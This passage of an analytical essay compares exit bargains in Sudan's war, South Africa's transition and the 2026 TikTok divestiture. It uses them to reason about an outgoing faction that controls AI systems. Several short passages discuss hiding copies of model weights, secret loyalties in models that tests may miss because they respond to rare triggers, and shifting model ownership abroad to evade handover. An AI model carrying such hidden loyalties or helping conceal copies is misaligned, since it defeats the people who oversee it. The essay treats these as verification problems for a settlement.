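Nobody has a reliable total for the war's dead. *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (allAfrica, 2026), by the conflict researcher Paola Vesco and colleagues, explains why the two best-known counts for 2025 differ so much. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counts about 19,000 deaths because it includes only those it can tie to a particular incident and takes the lowest figure when sources conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts more than 70,000 because it also accepts totals for a whole area or period. Most of the gap comes from El Fasher, a city in Darfur that the RSF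 captured in October 2025 after an 18-month siege. Researchers at Yale estimate that at least 60,000 people died there during and after the capture. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide.

Hunger and disease have killed many more people, and few of those deaths are recorded. *War-time mortality in Sudan* estimates that about 61,200 people died from all causes in Khartoum State between April 2023 and June 2024, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 209,000. About 26,000 of those deaths were violent, more than ACLED had recorded for the period. ACLED's figures are therefore best read as a minimum, as ACLED advises.

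The killing has continued in 2026. The UN Human Rights Office counted at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026).

Displacement is easier to measure. Radio Dabanga's *IOM* (2026) reports that the International Organization for Migration found 8,594,507 people displaced inside Sudan in October 2026. That is 26 per cent below the January 2025 peak. More than 4.6 million others have fled abroad, and over 5.2 million have gone home, often to ruins.

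### A force that pays for itself

A finance minister can normally restrain an army without confronting it, by delaying new weapons or holding spending flat, as Chile's ministers did. Neither method works well on a commander who pays his troops from his own revenue. Hamdok's ministers could not have stopped Hemedti from recruiting, because his men's wages did not depend on them. The army controlled the country's largest bank, and former officials told Cartier and colleagues that the army's companies undercut civilian rivals by avoiding import taxes. An outgoing faction that funded itself with the earnings of its own AI systems would be just as hard to restrain through a budget.

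Sudan's central bank froze the accounts of companies linked to the RSF on 5 September 2023, nearly five months into the war. *Kleptocracy versus Democracy* (Clingendael Institute, 2023) lists these companies. The RSF still took El Fasher two years later. A freeze before the war might have hurt the RSF more, but some of the Dagalo family's holdings were in the Emirates, where the central bank could not freeze them.

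However, private income is not necessary for a coup. Sudanese officers had already seized power in 1958, 1969 and 1989, before the army's business interests grew to this size. The money's role seems to have been narrower. It helped the junta survive 2022, when donors had cut it off, and sustained a second army that neither the treasury nor Burhan could force into a merger by withholding funds.

### Why a deadline can start a war

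The commitment problem is sharper when a commander must hand over his force on a known date, because he can compare what he could win by fighting now with what he expects to hold once he is defenceless. He does better by striking if

*pV − c > qS*

where *V* is the value of winning, *p* his chance of winning now, *c* the cost of fighting, *S* the value of what the other side promises him, and *q* the chance that it keeps the promise.

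Suppose victory is worth 100 to him, he has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and he would lose 20 in the war whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 20 to him. If the other side promises him 60 and he thinks the promise has a 30 per cent chance (*q*) of surviving, waiting is worth only 18, so he attacks. The numbers are invented, but they show why generous offers can fail. If an outside guarantor raised *q* to 50 per cent, the same offer would be worth 30 and he would wait.

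The merger talks put both commanders in this position. On the army's timetable, Hemedti stood to lose his independent force within two years, which gave the RSF a reason to attack early. On his own timetable, he would have had ten more years of gold and recruits, so Burhan could expect any later fight to be harder and had a reason to attack early himself. This may be why the length of the merger was so hard to settle, and it also means the theory does not depend on knowing who fired first.

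No outside party guaranteed a settlement in Sudan. Joint UN and African Union peacekeepers had ended their mission in Darfur at the end of 2020, and the diplomats who mediated in 2022 and 2023 had no troops. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in 1997 that armed groups treat their weapons as the only security for a settlement, and that civil wars rarely end by agreement unless a third party guarantees it. The analyst Sergey Eledinov applies this argument to Sudan in *Nobody Hands Over a Gun for Nothing* (allAfrica, 2026). In October 2026 Burhan was still refusing to negotiate and demanding that the RSF leave the cities and gather in parts of Darfur before any truce.

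A deadline for giving up command is not enough on its own to cause an attack. Pinochet left the Chilean army on the date set for him, but he had a Senate seat waiting, and the army stayed intact under a successor from its own ranks. Hemedti, by contrast, would have lost the Rapid Support Forces as a separate force.

### Other explanations

Egypt has backed the army, and UN experts have judged credible the reports that the United Arab Emirates armed the RSF. The Emirates deny this. Foreign support probably explains much of why the war has lasted more than three years. It explains less about when the war began, since both forces had foreign backers throughout the transition. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the forces' own revenue, because Gulf payments for fighters in Yemen helped make the RSF independent.

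Fear of prosecution fits the coup of 2021 well. The generals faced an inquiry into the killings of 3 June, many RSF commanders came from militias accused of war crimes in Darfur, and a civilian chair would have brought trials closer. It fits the war of 2023 less well, because it gave Burhan and Hemedti a common interest against the civilians. The fear may still have made both men less willing to accept a weak position after the merger, which would be consistent with the calculation above, as a lower value for *S* or *q*.

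Personal rivalry has the opposite problem. It fits 2023, when two ambitious men wanted the same position, but explains little about 2021, when they seized power together. It also depends on there being two armies. A deputy who merely disliked his superior could have resigned or been dismissed, but Hemedti had a force and an income that Burhan could not take from him by decree.

The approaching loss of power is the only explanation that covers both dates, but this supports it less than it seems to, because a deadline would have pushed the generals to act whatever their motive. A general who feared prison and one who feared losing his gold would both have moved before the handover. Telling these motives apart would require evidence from the generals themselves or from a change in the terms, such as a merger that guaranteed immunity but took their companies. The negotiators never got far enough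 to try such a change.

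## South Africa, 1989–1999: weapons destroyed, shared office with an end date, amnesty for disclosure

South Africa's last white government accepted something close to a deal that nobody offered Sudan's generals, a merger that took their forces and guaranteed their safety. The National Party had ruled since 1948 through apartheid, a system of racial segregation that denied the black majority the vote. Between 1989 and 1994 it dismantled its nuclear weapons and negotiated an end to its rule with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. It kept neither an army of its own nor a veto. In return, it got a share of the cabinet until 1999, job protection for officials, and an amnesty for people who confessed.

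### Six bombs and part of a seventh

South African scientists began secret work on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for use in mining. The country's leaders turned this into a weapons programme in 1974, according to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, dates the official change to about 1977.

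The first device received its uranium in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, finished a second in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. The government had decided in 1985 to stop at seven, and the uranium core of the seventh was ready when work ended. The government planned to say nothing about the bombs unless an enemy threatened South African territory. It would then tell a power such as the United States in private, and announce or test a bomb only if no help came. Stumpf writes that the strategy never went beyond the first phase, silence.

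F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and asked for a plan to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The plant that made the highly enriched uranium shut on 1 February 1990, and he gave the written order to destroy the weapons on 26 February. From July, technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The last of it arrived on the night of 5 September 1991.

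South Africa had meanwhile joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections. South Africa's inspection agreement took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last uranium had gone back. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Staff finished destroying them on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament about the bombs, which the public had not known about.

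### How inspectors checked the account

Enrichment splits natural uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large depleted remainder. The process does not create or destroy uranium-235, so the books should balance:

*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the remainder + losses*

If the government had hidden enough material for another bomb, the declared amounts should fall short of the feed.

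The inspectors' first calculations showed apparent discrepancies. The leftover depleted uranium filled more than 270 cylinders, which together held far more uranium-235 than the bombs did. Nobody had measured it precisely because it was worth so little, and even a small error could have hidden enough uranium for a weapon. The plant had also lost a large amount of gas in an accident in 1979. The inspectors therefore worked through thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant stood idle, to estimate how much it could have produced. After 21 months they concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's capacity. They had not yet resolved a discrepancy at a second, larger plant, which made low-enriched reactor fuel.

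They also audited every recorded transfer of weapons-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, and compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each bomb. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, or how staff had taken apart the first device.

Outsiders had reasons to doubt de Klerk's account. Carlin (1993), in *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'*, pointed to the shredded documents. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported analyst Gary Milhollin's estimate that 250 kilograms of enriched uranium were unaccounted for, beyond the 150 that six bombs would have needed. The inspectors' verdict six months later is better evidence, since they had the plant's own records. But the IAEA acknowledged that such a check needed a great deal of cooperation from the government under inspection.

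The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than designing a new one. By that standard, some components, photographs and drawings still had to be destroyed. The inspectors asked the government to keep the archive for three months, in case they had more questions, and then destroy it too.

### Why the government gave the bombs up

The official explanation was that the threat had passed. De Klerk (1993), in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, cited the agreement to withdraw 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola, the coming independence of Namibia and the end of the Cold War. The bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations, and joining the treaty would reopen trade in nuclear technology. Stumpf adds that the government had seen no point in joining earlier because it believed that the sanctions were a response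 to apartheid and would continue until apartheid ended. Disarmament therefore began to bring benefits only once reform was under way.

Outside observers have often suspected that the National Party also wanted to keep the bomb from an ANC government. The timing fits, since De Klerk signed the order in the same month that he lifted the ban on the ANC and released Nelson Mandela. Neither his speech nor Stumpf's account mentions this motive, though they would be unlikely to. But the government had capped the programme in 1985, long before it expected to lose power, and it left the enriched uranium in the country, where the next government inherited it under inspection. The shredding of the designs is weak evidence either way, because the inspectors themselves wanted them destroyed. Both motives probably mattered.

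The day after the announcement, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) described it as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Stumpf has said that the government kept quiet in 1991 partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

More important for exit bargains, the bombs could not protect anyone in the outgoing faction. A weapon meant to draw Washington into a regional war would not have stopped a court in Pretoria from trying a police general. By giving it up, the National Party lost prestige and some bargaining power abroad, but little personal safety. A faction that polices a country with AI would lose its protection if it gave up that AI. South Africa is therefore weak evidence that such a faction would disarm, but better evidence that rulers who do disarm may prefer to destroy a weapon rather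 than hand it to their opponents. An AI faction could similarly offer to delete its model.

### Slovo's sunset clause

The guarantees the National Party did rely on came largely from Joe Slovo, who chaired the South African Communist Party, the ANC's ally, and had been chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing. In 1992 he proposed a sunset clause in the new constitution that would require the winning party to share power for a fixed number of years. *ANC radical softens his line* (Carlin, 1992) reports that Slovo had three to five years in mind, along with secure jobs and pensions for officials, soldiers and police, and an amnesty where necessary.

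Slovo called his motives purely selfish. Neither side had won the long conflict, so neither would surrender at the negotiating table. The ANC would win an election, but the army, police, courts and civil service would be unchanged the next day. *The story of the Sunset Clause*, by We the People SA, points out that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over. Slovo thought most white officials cared more about their pensions than about politics. If the ANC protected those pensions, the officials would have less reason to help anyone sabotage the new government.

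Many in the ANC were appalled. Pallo Jordan, a member of its National Working Committee, said that by adopting the proposals on the civil service, police and army the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". He argued that leniency from democrats had always emboldened armed forces. *Winning democracy in South Africa* (Dixon, 1992) describes this criticism and Slovo's reply that waiting for a complete surrender was also a gamble because the economy was deteriorating. The committee adopted the outline of Slovo's plan that November. De Klerk had wanted the constitution to make power-sharing permanent but settled for a fixed term, according to The Independent on Sunday's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule*.

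Jordan's warning fits Chile in 1990 and Sudan in 2021 quite well. But the armed forces in both countries kept their own commanders and income, while Slovo offered soldiers their salaries and pensions.

### What the guarantees gave, and when they ended

The interim constitution, in force from the election of April 1994, turned these ideas into rules (South African Government, *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993*, 1993). The permanent constitution of 1996 carried some of the rules forward in a schedule that the government publishes with it.

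| Guarantee | Terms | End |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet seats | Any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim ministries in proportion to its size | 30 April 1999 |
| Deputy presidency | Any party with 80 seats could name a deputy president | 30 April 1999 |
| Officials' jobs | Staff stayed in post, and the government could not cut their pensionable pay | No fixed date; the 1996 schedule kept the rule on jobs but not the one on pay |
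| Soldiers' posts | Membership of a single new National Defence Force | No fixed date; a law could provide for reducing numbers |
| Amnesty | Political crimes committed from March 1960 to 10 May 1994 | Applications closed on 30 September 1997 |

The minority parties could not block decisions. The interim constitution distinguished between acting "in consultation with" someone, which required that person's agreement, and acting "after consultation", which required only a fair hearing. The president had to hear the other parties on the division of ministries but could then decide alone. In Sudan, by contrast, the Sovereignty Council's voting rule let the generals block any decision they disliked. De Klerk's party left the cabinet in 1996, three years early, and the government carried on without it. The constitution had allowed for this by letting parties decline their seats.

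Job protection came with a safeguard against last-minute favours. A commission under a judge could reverse any contract, promotion or benefit that officials received between April 1993 and September 1994 if it found the award improper. A faction that controls AI systems might sign long maintenance contracts with its own engineers in its last months in office, and a new government would want the same power to review them.

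The merger of the armed forces was the sharpest difference from Sudan. The new force combined the old army, the armies of the "homelands" (territories that apartheid governments had set aside for black South Africans) and the fighters of liberation movements that took part in the election. The constitution banned private armies and transferred the merged forces' weapons and property to the new force. The president appointed its chief, who took direction from the defence minister, and parliament approved its budget every year.

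The armed forces were legally unified on the first day, though sorting out ranks and numbers could take years. The old army's officers kept their careers but no longer had a separate force to defend, so they faced no later deadline for losing one. In Sudan, Burhan and Hemedti argued over whether a handover should come in two years or ten, and each had reason to strike before it.

### Amnesty in return for disclosure

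South Africa's parliament set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1995, with Archbishop Desmond Tutu as chair, and one of its committees could grant amnesty to individuals. The 1996 constitution protected these amnesty rules from challenge under the bill of rights. Chile's military government, by contrast, had pardoned its own side by decree, without asking anyone to confess.

The standard amnesty application form asked for details of the act, the victims, the political aim, any orders and any benefit the applicant had received, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*. The committee's staff rejected late applications. The committee refused amnesty for acts committed for personal gain or out of malice. Applications involving gross violations of human rights went to a public hearing unless they had already failed on other grounds. A panel of at least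 three members, one of them a judge, made each decision.

Applicants had to tell the whole truth about the incident, and the committee refused any application that was untruthful on a material point. At its peak, the committee had 32 investigators, who checked accounts against police files, court records and statements from victims and witnesses. Confessions mattered more because state bodies had destroyed records on a large scale in the early 1990s, according to the commission's report.

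The committee did not hold to its own standard in November 1997, when it gave amnesty to 37 ANC members, some of them senior leaders, who had named no specific acts. They had accepted responsibility for whatever ANC members did in carrying out the organisation's policies. A court set the decision aside in 1998.

About one in eight applicants for amnesty succeeded. By 1 November 2000 the amnesty committee had received 7,112 applications, granted 849 and refused 5,392, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Amnesty Hearings & Decisions*. Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty* gives 913 grants and 5,457 refusals by March 2001.

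That makes the process look harsher than it was for its intended applicants. Most refusals seem to have come early, when the committee turned down applications for crimes with no political aim. Between March and November 2000, when it was hearing harder cases, it granted 206 applications and refused 103. Thirty members of one security police unit applied for amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders. The committee granted it in 120 instances and refused it in nine, according to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business. Tutu truth and reconciliation*.

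An applicant who was refused amnesty could still face trial, or stay in prison if a court had already convicted him. The main criticism is that prosecutors then did very little about people who had been refused or had never applied. Fear of prosecution had led the first five men from that police unit to apply. Leading politicians were less worried. Shortly before the deadline, only a handful of applications had come from members of the former white government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deadline in S. Africa Spurs Amnesty Pleas*.

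In 2002 the government pardoned 33 prisoners, including some whom the committee had refused amnesty. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International objected to the pardons and to talk of a further amnesty aimed partly at former soldiers. People who had kept silent had mostly been right to think it was safe, and in 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a judicial commission to investigate whether anyone had deliberately blocked the apartheid-era cases.

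### Immunity for a faction that controlled AI

An AI faction would want immunity for seizing power, and for the surveillance, arrests and killings that its systems carried out or helped with. This would raise the same problem as the case of the 37 ANC members. A leader who gives an AI system a broad goal may not know what it did to whom, and so could not describe the acts as South Africa's rules required. Amnesty for "everything the system did" would be a blanket amnesty. A sensible rule would require leaders to hand over their instructions and the system's activity logs, and would limit immunity to acts that appear in them. Even then, the immunity would bind only domestic courts. Pinochet was arrested in London despite the amnesty in Chile.

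An amnesty can protect people without letting them keep their assets. The South African committee asked what applicants had gained and refused amnesty for acts done for personal profit. Similarly, a settlement could forgive a faction's members for illegally holding an AI model up to a set date, while transferring the model, the data centres and the profits to the state. Keeping a copy after that date would be a new crime.

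Immunity could then depend on a declaration by each member of the faction, covering three kinds of asset:

| What a member must declare | How the new government could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights, including backups and models derived from them | Search data centres and storage, and read transfer logs | A copy on a drive that nobody knows about |
| Every access key: passwords, remote accounts, and the codes that approve updates | Replace all of them | Little, if the replacement is complete |
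| Every hidden instruction, including any secret loyalty | Test the model and inspect its training records, or retire it | Tests may miss a behaviour that only a rare signal sets off |

A member who lied on a material point would lose immunity for everything. Whether that deters him depends on the odds of discovery. He does better by hiding a copy if

*(1 − d)K > dL*

where *K* is what a secret copy is worth to him, *d* the chance that someone finds out, and *L* what he would lose if they did. If *d* is 10 per cent, the loss must be more than nine times the value of the copy to deter him. South Africa's experience also suggests that *L* can shrink to almost nothing once prosecutors lose interest.

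The chance of discovery depends heavily on how many people know. If each person who knows about the copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of revealing it (an invented figure), the chance of discovery is 96 per cent when thirty people know and 27 per cent when three do. Separate applications help, because each member must wonder what the others are declaring. Conditional immunity should therefore work best against a regime with many accomplices, like the security police, and worst against a faction that needed few because machines did the work.

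A court or a panel like South Africa's would also have to decide what counts as a lie, and people would need time to correct honest omissions, such as a backup an engineer forgot. If the new government could cancel immunity by alleging a hidden copy, the faction's members would be right not to trust the promise.

### What the inspectors could count

Some of the nuclear inspection methods would carry over to AI. Inspectors could visit data centres, interview staff and compare records from different organisations. Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so they could also use power bills and chip logs to estimate how much training the faction had done, then check whether its declared models account for it. This resembles the work on the enrichment plant's capacity, but the match would be rougher because failed training runs also use electricity.

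Inspectors in South Africa could reason that any enriched uranium hidden in a secret vault would be missing from somewhere else. There is no equivalent check for AI systems. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so there is no expected total to compare with the declared copies. Finding and deleting any number of copies would not show how many are left.

The order of events matters more with AI than it did in South Africa. De Klerk's staff shredded most of the weapons documents before the inspectors could read them, but the inspectors could still check the uranium because the material and the plant's operating records still existed. With AI, logs of who copied which files, and where to, may be the only trace of an extra copy. A settlement would therefore need to give the logs to a neutral party before anyone deleted a model, and keep them there for much longer than three months.

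## TikTok, 2020–2026: a seller that kept a stake and the algorithm

When ByteDance, the Beijing company that built the short-video app TikTok, sold the app's American business in January 2026, it gave up formal control but kept about a fifth of the shares and the software that decides what people watch. It held on to much more than South Africa's old rulers, who destroyed their nuclear bombs and merged their army into the new state's.

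The TikTok sale was a bargain over who controls a learned system, and the buyer's side began by demanding complete separation from ByteDance. It differs from a government leaving office because the seller is a company, and American officials feared Chinese influence, not a coup. TikTok's recommendation algorithm learns from what each person watches, likes and skips to predict which video will hold their attention next. About 170 million Americans were using it when Congress acted. Officials worried that China could obtain their data, because Chinese law obliges ByteDance to help the country's intelligence services, or could have the company bias the feed. TikTok has denied both accusations.

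### The 2024 law and China's veto

Donald Trump first ordered a sale of TikTok in 2020. Three years later ByteDance offered an alternative called Project Texas. Under this plan, ByteDance would store American data in the United States with the cloud company Oracle, set up an independent board and let American officials examine its code, according to *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026). Congress was not satisfied, and in April 2024 it passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

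Under the ban, American companies could no longer host TikTok or offer it in their app stores. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for the whole American audience. To escape the ban, ByteDance needed a "qualified divestiture", which the president had to approve on two tests. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, quotes both. The first test was that no foreign adversary could control the app, though a stake below 20 per cent did not count as control. The second ruled out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any agreement to share data.

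ByteDance also could not sell the algorithm outright without Beijing's approval, because China has restricted exports of recommendation technology since 2020. American and Chinese officials agreed on a framework in Madrid in September 2025, during talks that also covered tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). When the deal closed, Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for approving it.

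An outgoing faction could probably create a veto like this on purpose by moving ownership of its models to a company abroad before talks began. Its negotiators could then truthfully say that they had no authority to give the models up.

The deadline for a sale was 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and ByteDance took the app offline the next day. It came back within hours, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised more time. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if binding sale agreements already existed. Trump granted five extensions without certifying any such agreement and told the attorney general not to enforce the law, according to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), which the lawyer Brendan Ballou filed for three people suing the president. The attorney general also wrote to reassure companies such as Apple, Google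 and Oracle. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025) called the reasoning in those letters a radical theory of presidential power.

In Chile, the guarantees to the outgoing side weakened over decades, but in the TikTok case the restriction on the outgoing side failed the day after the deadline. Enforcing it would have meant taking a popular app away from half the country. A new government that depended on a faction's AI for tax collection or policing would find strict terms even harder to enforce.

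### What closed in January 2026

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15 per cent each. According to a staff memo reported by Fortune (2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30.1 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for other new investors. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, as Lv (2025) pointed out in *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*.

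The closing announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, names seven directors, most of them American. One is Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still owns. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each have an executive on the board, and an independent director chairs the security committee. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, both came from TikTok.

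The venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm. It licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, retrains it on American data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also helps review the source code and, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, audits the venture's compliance with the security terms. ByteDance's own American subsidiaries kept e-commerce, advertising, marketing and the links between the American app and TikTok in the rest of the world.

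Those parts make most of the money. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* cites a forecast of more than $23 billion in American sales through TikTok Shop in 2026. The deal valued the venture at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising in a year. Gordon suggests that the venture's limited responsibilities may explain the low price. Ballou's filing attributes the price to political favouritism and says the White House turned away a $20 billion offer from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt.

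Bloomberg has reported that the venture may also pay ByteDance a licence fee of up to half of its American profits. If the fee were half and the owners divided the rest by shareholding, ByteDance would receive about 60 per cent of the venture's profits (50 per cent, plus 19.9 per cent of the other half), far more than its share of the votes. Chile's army was in a similar position after 2005, when it had few formal powers left but still received a tenth of the copper revenue.

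### Who can run, change, copy and switch off the algorithm

| Power | Joint venture and Oracle | ByteDance | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Run the American service on Oracle's machines | Runs TikTok elsewhere | How long the licence lasts and which systems it covers |
| Change | Retrain the algorithm and review its code | Owns the code and can develop it further | Who writes updates, and whether the venture can refuse them |
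| Copy | Hold a licensed version | Keeps the original and all rights to it | Whether the venture could keep its version after the licence ended, and whether retrained models go back to ByteDance |
| Switch off | Can stop the servers | May be able to end the licence | The grounds for ending it |

Outsiders know little about the most important power here, which is the power to change the algorithm. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* says that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't alter it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. That would leave ByteDance with considerable influence, though nobody has published the licence to confirm it. In a letter of 29 May 2026 to Presser, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would go on overseeing it, and requested a copy of the licence.

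How much control ByteDance keeps through the licence depends on whether the company transfers the algorithm once or keeps supplying updates. After a one-time transfer, the venture would effectively own a working version, and ByteDance's influence would fade as the two versions diverged. If ByteDance kept supplying updates, the venture would still depend on it, as armies depend on the makers of Claude and Starlink.

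ByteDance may also have a simpler way to control the American app. According to Ballou's filing, the Apple and Google app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as its publisher, and it has the same identification number in Apple's store as the app in Russia, Iraq and many other countries. A publisher can normally issue new versions of an app or withdraw it. The companies may just not have updated the listing, but if so, it is odd that they left it for months in a deal about separation.

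The American government can also shut the service down by enforcing the 2024 law against Oracle and the app stores, though it has already shown reluctance to do so.

### What retraining and code review can catch

Retraining sounds like a thorough cleaning, but how much it removes depends on what the engineers retrain. A simplified feed might rank each video by

*score = a × P(finish) + b × P(share) + c × P(follow)*

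where each *P* is the model's prediction of what a particular viewer will do, and people choose *a*, *b* and *c*. Retraining on American data changes the predictions. It does not change *a*, *b* and *c*, or any rule in the surrounding code. Suppose that code multiplies the score of every video about one subject by 0.8. A video that scored 10 would fall to 8 and lose its place to a rival that scored 9, and it would go on losing it after any amount of retraining. Markey asked whether the licence covers ranking, the selection of candidate videos, classification and moderation for much this reason.

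If engineers only adjust ByteDance's weights, some of the old algorithm's tendencies may survive, but training a model from scratch costs more and loses much of what made the app good. The American data also come from people who watched what the old algorithm showed them. If it rarely showed a subject, the new model has few examples of people's interest in that subject. According to Markey, the venture had not explained by late May what it would retrain, on which data or when.

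Code review is supposed to catch what retraining misses. In the 2024 court case, David Newman, a Justice Department official, said the source code had about two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. That is around 1.8 million lines a day, without allowing for updates. Newman also doubted that any review could prove that a feature served commercial ends. Code that demotes videos on one subject would look the same whether it was written for Beijing, for advertisers or because users kept skipping those videos.

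Markey adds that ByteDance could put a harmful change in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to choose between installing the patch at once and leaving users exposed while it checked. The problem would be worse with a more capable AI system, because engineers cannot work out its behaviour by reading its code.

Oracle is also in an awkward position as auditor, because it hosts the system it checks, owns 15 per cent of the venture and has an executive on its board. The inspectors who checked South Africa's uranium had no financial stake in the bomb programme. The venture also promises certification by outside cybersecurity experts, but the standards it names cover data protection and security, so a company could meet them and still run a slanted feed.

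### Does the deal satisfy the law?

In an order of September 2025, Trump declared that the sale would qualify once the parties carried it out. The Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* summarises the reasoning, which was that Americans would own most of the venture and control it, and ByteDance would hold less than 20 per cent. The law leaves the decision to the president, so his order settled the matter for now.

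The fullest official defence is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of July 2026, though it addresses only whether federal employees may have TikTok on their work phones. A 2022 law had banned the app from those phones if ByteDance or a company it "owned" developed or provided it. The office argued that a company's owner is whoever controls it, just as people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta although many others hold shares. It said a minority shareholder could not order the venture to leak data or undo its security rules. It also reasoned that ByteDance no longer "developed" the American version, because the venture was retraining the app's most important component.

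That last step relies heavily on retraining. The office took its facts largely from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, and conceded that different facts could undermine its reading of "owned". It did not examine the licence. So the best argument for the deal is strong on the ownership test but barely covers the ban on an operational relationship.

Markey thinks the licence breaks the spirit of the law and possibly its letter. His view is useful because he is not firmly in either camp. He opposed the 2024 law as rushed and wanted TikTok to stay online, but he still regards the security risk as real. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a harder line on China, reaches a similar view. FDD (2026) warns that Beijing can still influence what the app shows.

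The most detailed allegations come from a former ByteDance employee, "John Doe", in Ballou's filing. Doe says the venture has too few engineers, relies on ByteDance's to maintain the app, and shares ByteDance's legal and personnel staff and internal software. The venture's data scientists are mostly new, according to Doe, so they write their searches of American user data with help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, and often send the results back. Doe also says the two companies jointly approved bringing back precise location tracking, which ByteDance had dropped after employees used it to follow journalists.

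The venture's lawyer told the government that ByteDance staff may not directly access or retrieve data from the secure American system. Both accounts could be true, because a rule against direct access would not stop the venture's own staff from running a search and emailing the totals. That would still be data sharing under the 2024 law.

Doe lost his job in the separation and holds ByteDance stock that he says the cheap sale devalued, so he has reasons to be angry. But TikTok made a similar point in 2024. It told the court that moving the source code to a new owner was technologically impossible, and that new engineers would need years to learn it and would depend on ByteDance's software tools. TikTok may have exaggerated, because it was trying to show that the law amounted to a ban, but the change in ownership did not make the two billion lines of code easier to maintain.

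The two camps partly disagree about how the danger would arise. If the danger is an owner giving orders, the sale removed most of it and improved on Project Texas, which had left ByteDance as owner. The sale changed much less if the danger lies in code that only the seller fully understands. The statute covers both routes. It bans "any cooperation" over the algorithm, which on its plain wording is hard to reconcile with the licence, though a one-time transfer would be easier to defend.

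### What has happened since

Within days of the closing, users complained that TikTok was hiding videos critical of Trump during protests in Minnesota against immigration raids. The venture blamed a power cut at an American data centre. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression and ordered a state investigation. Whatever the cause, the complaint was about the new owners, some of them donors to the president, who had acquired the power that Congress feared in ByteDance's hands.

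Two shareholders in TikTok's competitors had sued over the deal on 5 March 2026, and Doe joined them later. The D.C. Circuit's *Tan v. Trump April 29 Per Curiam Order* (2026) accepted their amended petition and let Doe remain anonymous, but declined to speed up the case. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners had sued too late and had suffered no injury that a court could remedy. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the judges decided in July to leave those arguments to the panel that will hear the whole case, and the case was still open in mid-November. No court has yet ruled on whether the licence is legal.

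On 10 August the White House budget office lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices, in a memorandum of a few lines (Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*). Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in the change (EPIC (2026), in *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next*). ByteDance and the venture do not seem to have argued publicly over updates or the fee, which may mean that the arrangement works or that neither has yet wanted something the other refused.

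### A stake and a licence together

ByteDance's minority stake and its ownership of the algorithm would each be fairly ordinary alone. Investors hold minority stakes in companies they do not run, and companies license software from competitors. Together they give ByteDance a director who hears the venture's plans, an income that grows with the app, and ownership of the component that is hardest for the venture to replace. A count of votes doesn't measure this influence, and the same is true where a company's founders separate voting power from shares, as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

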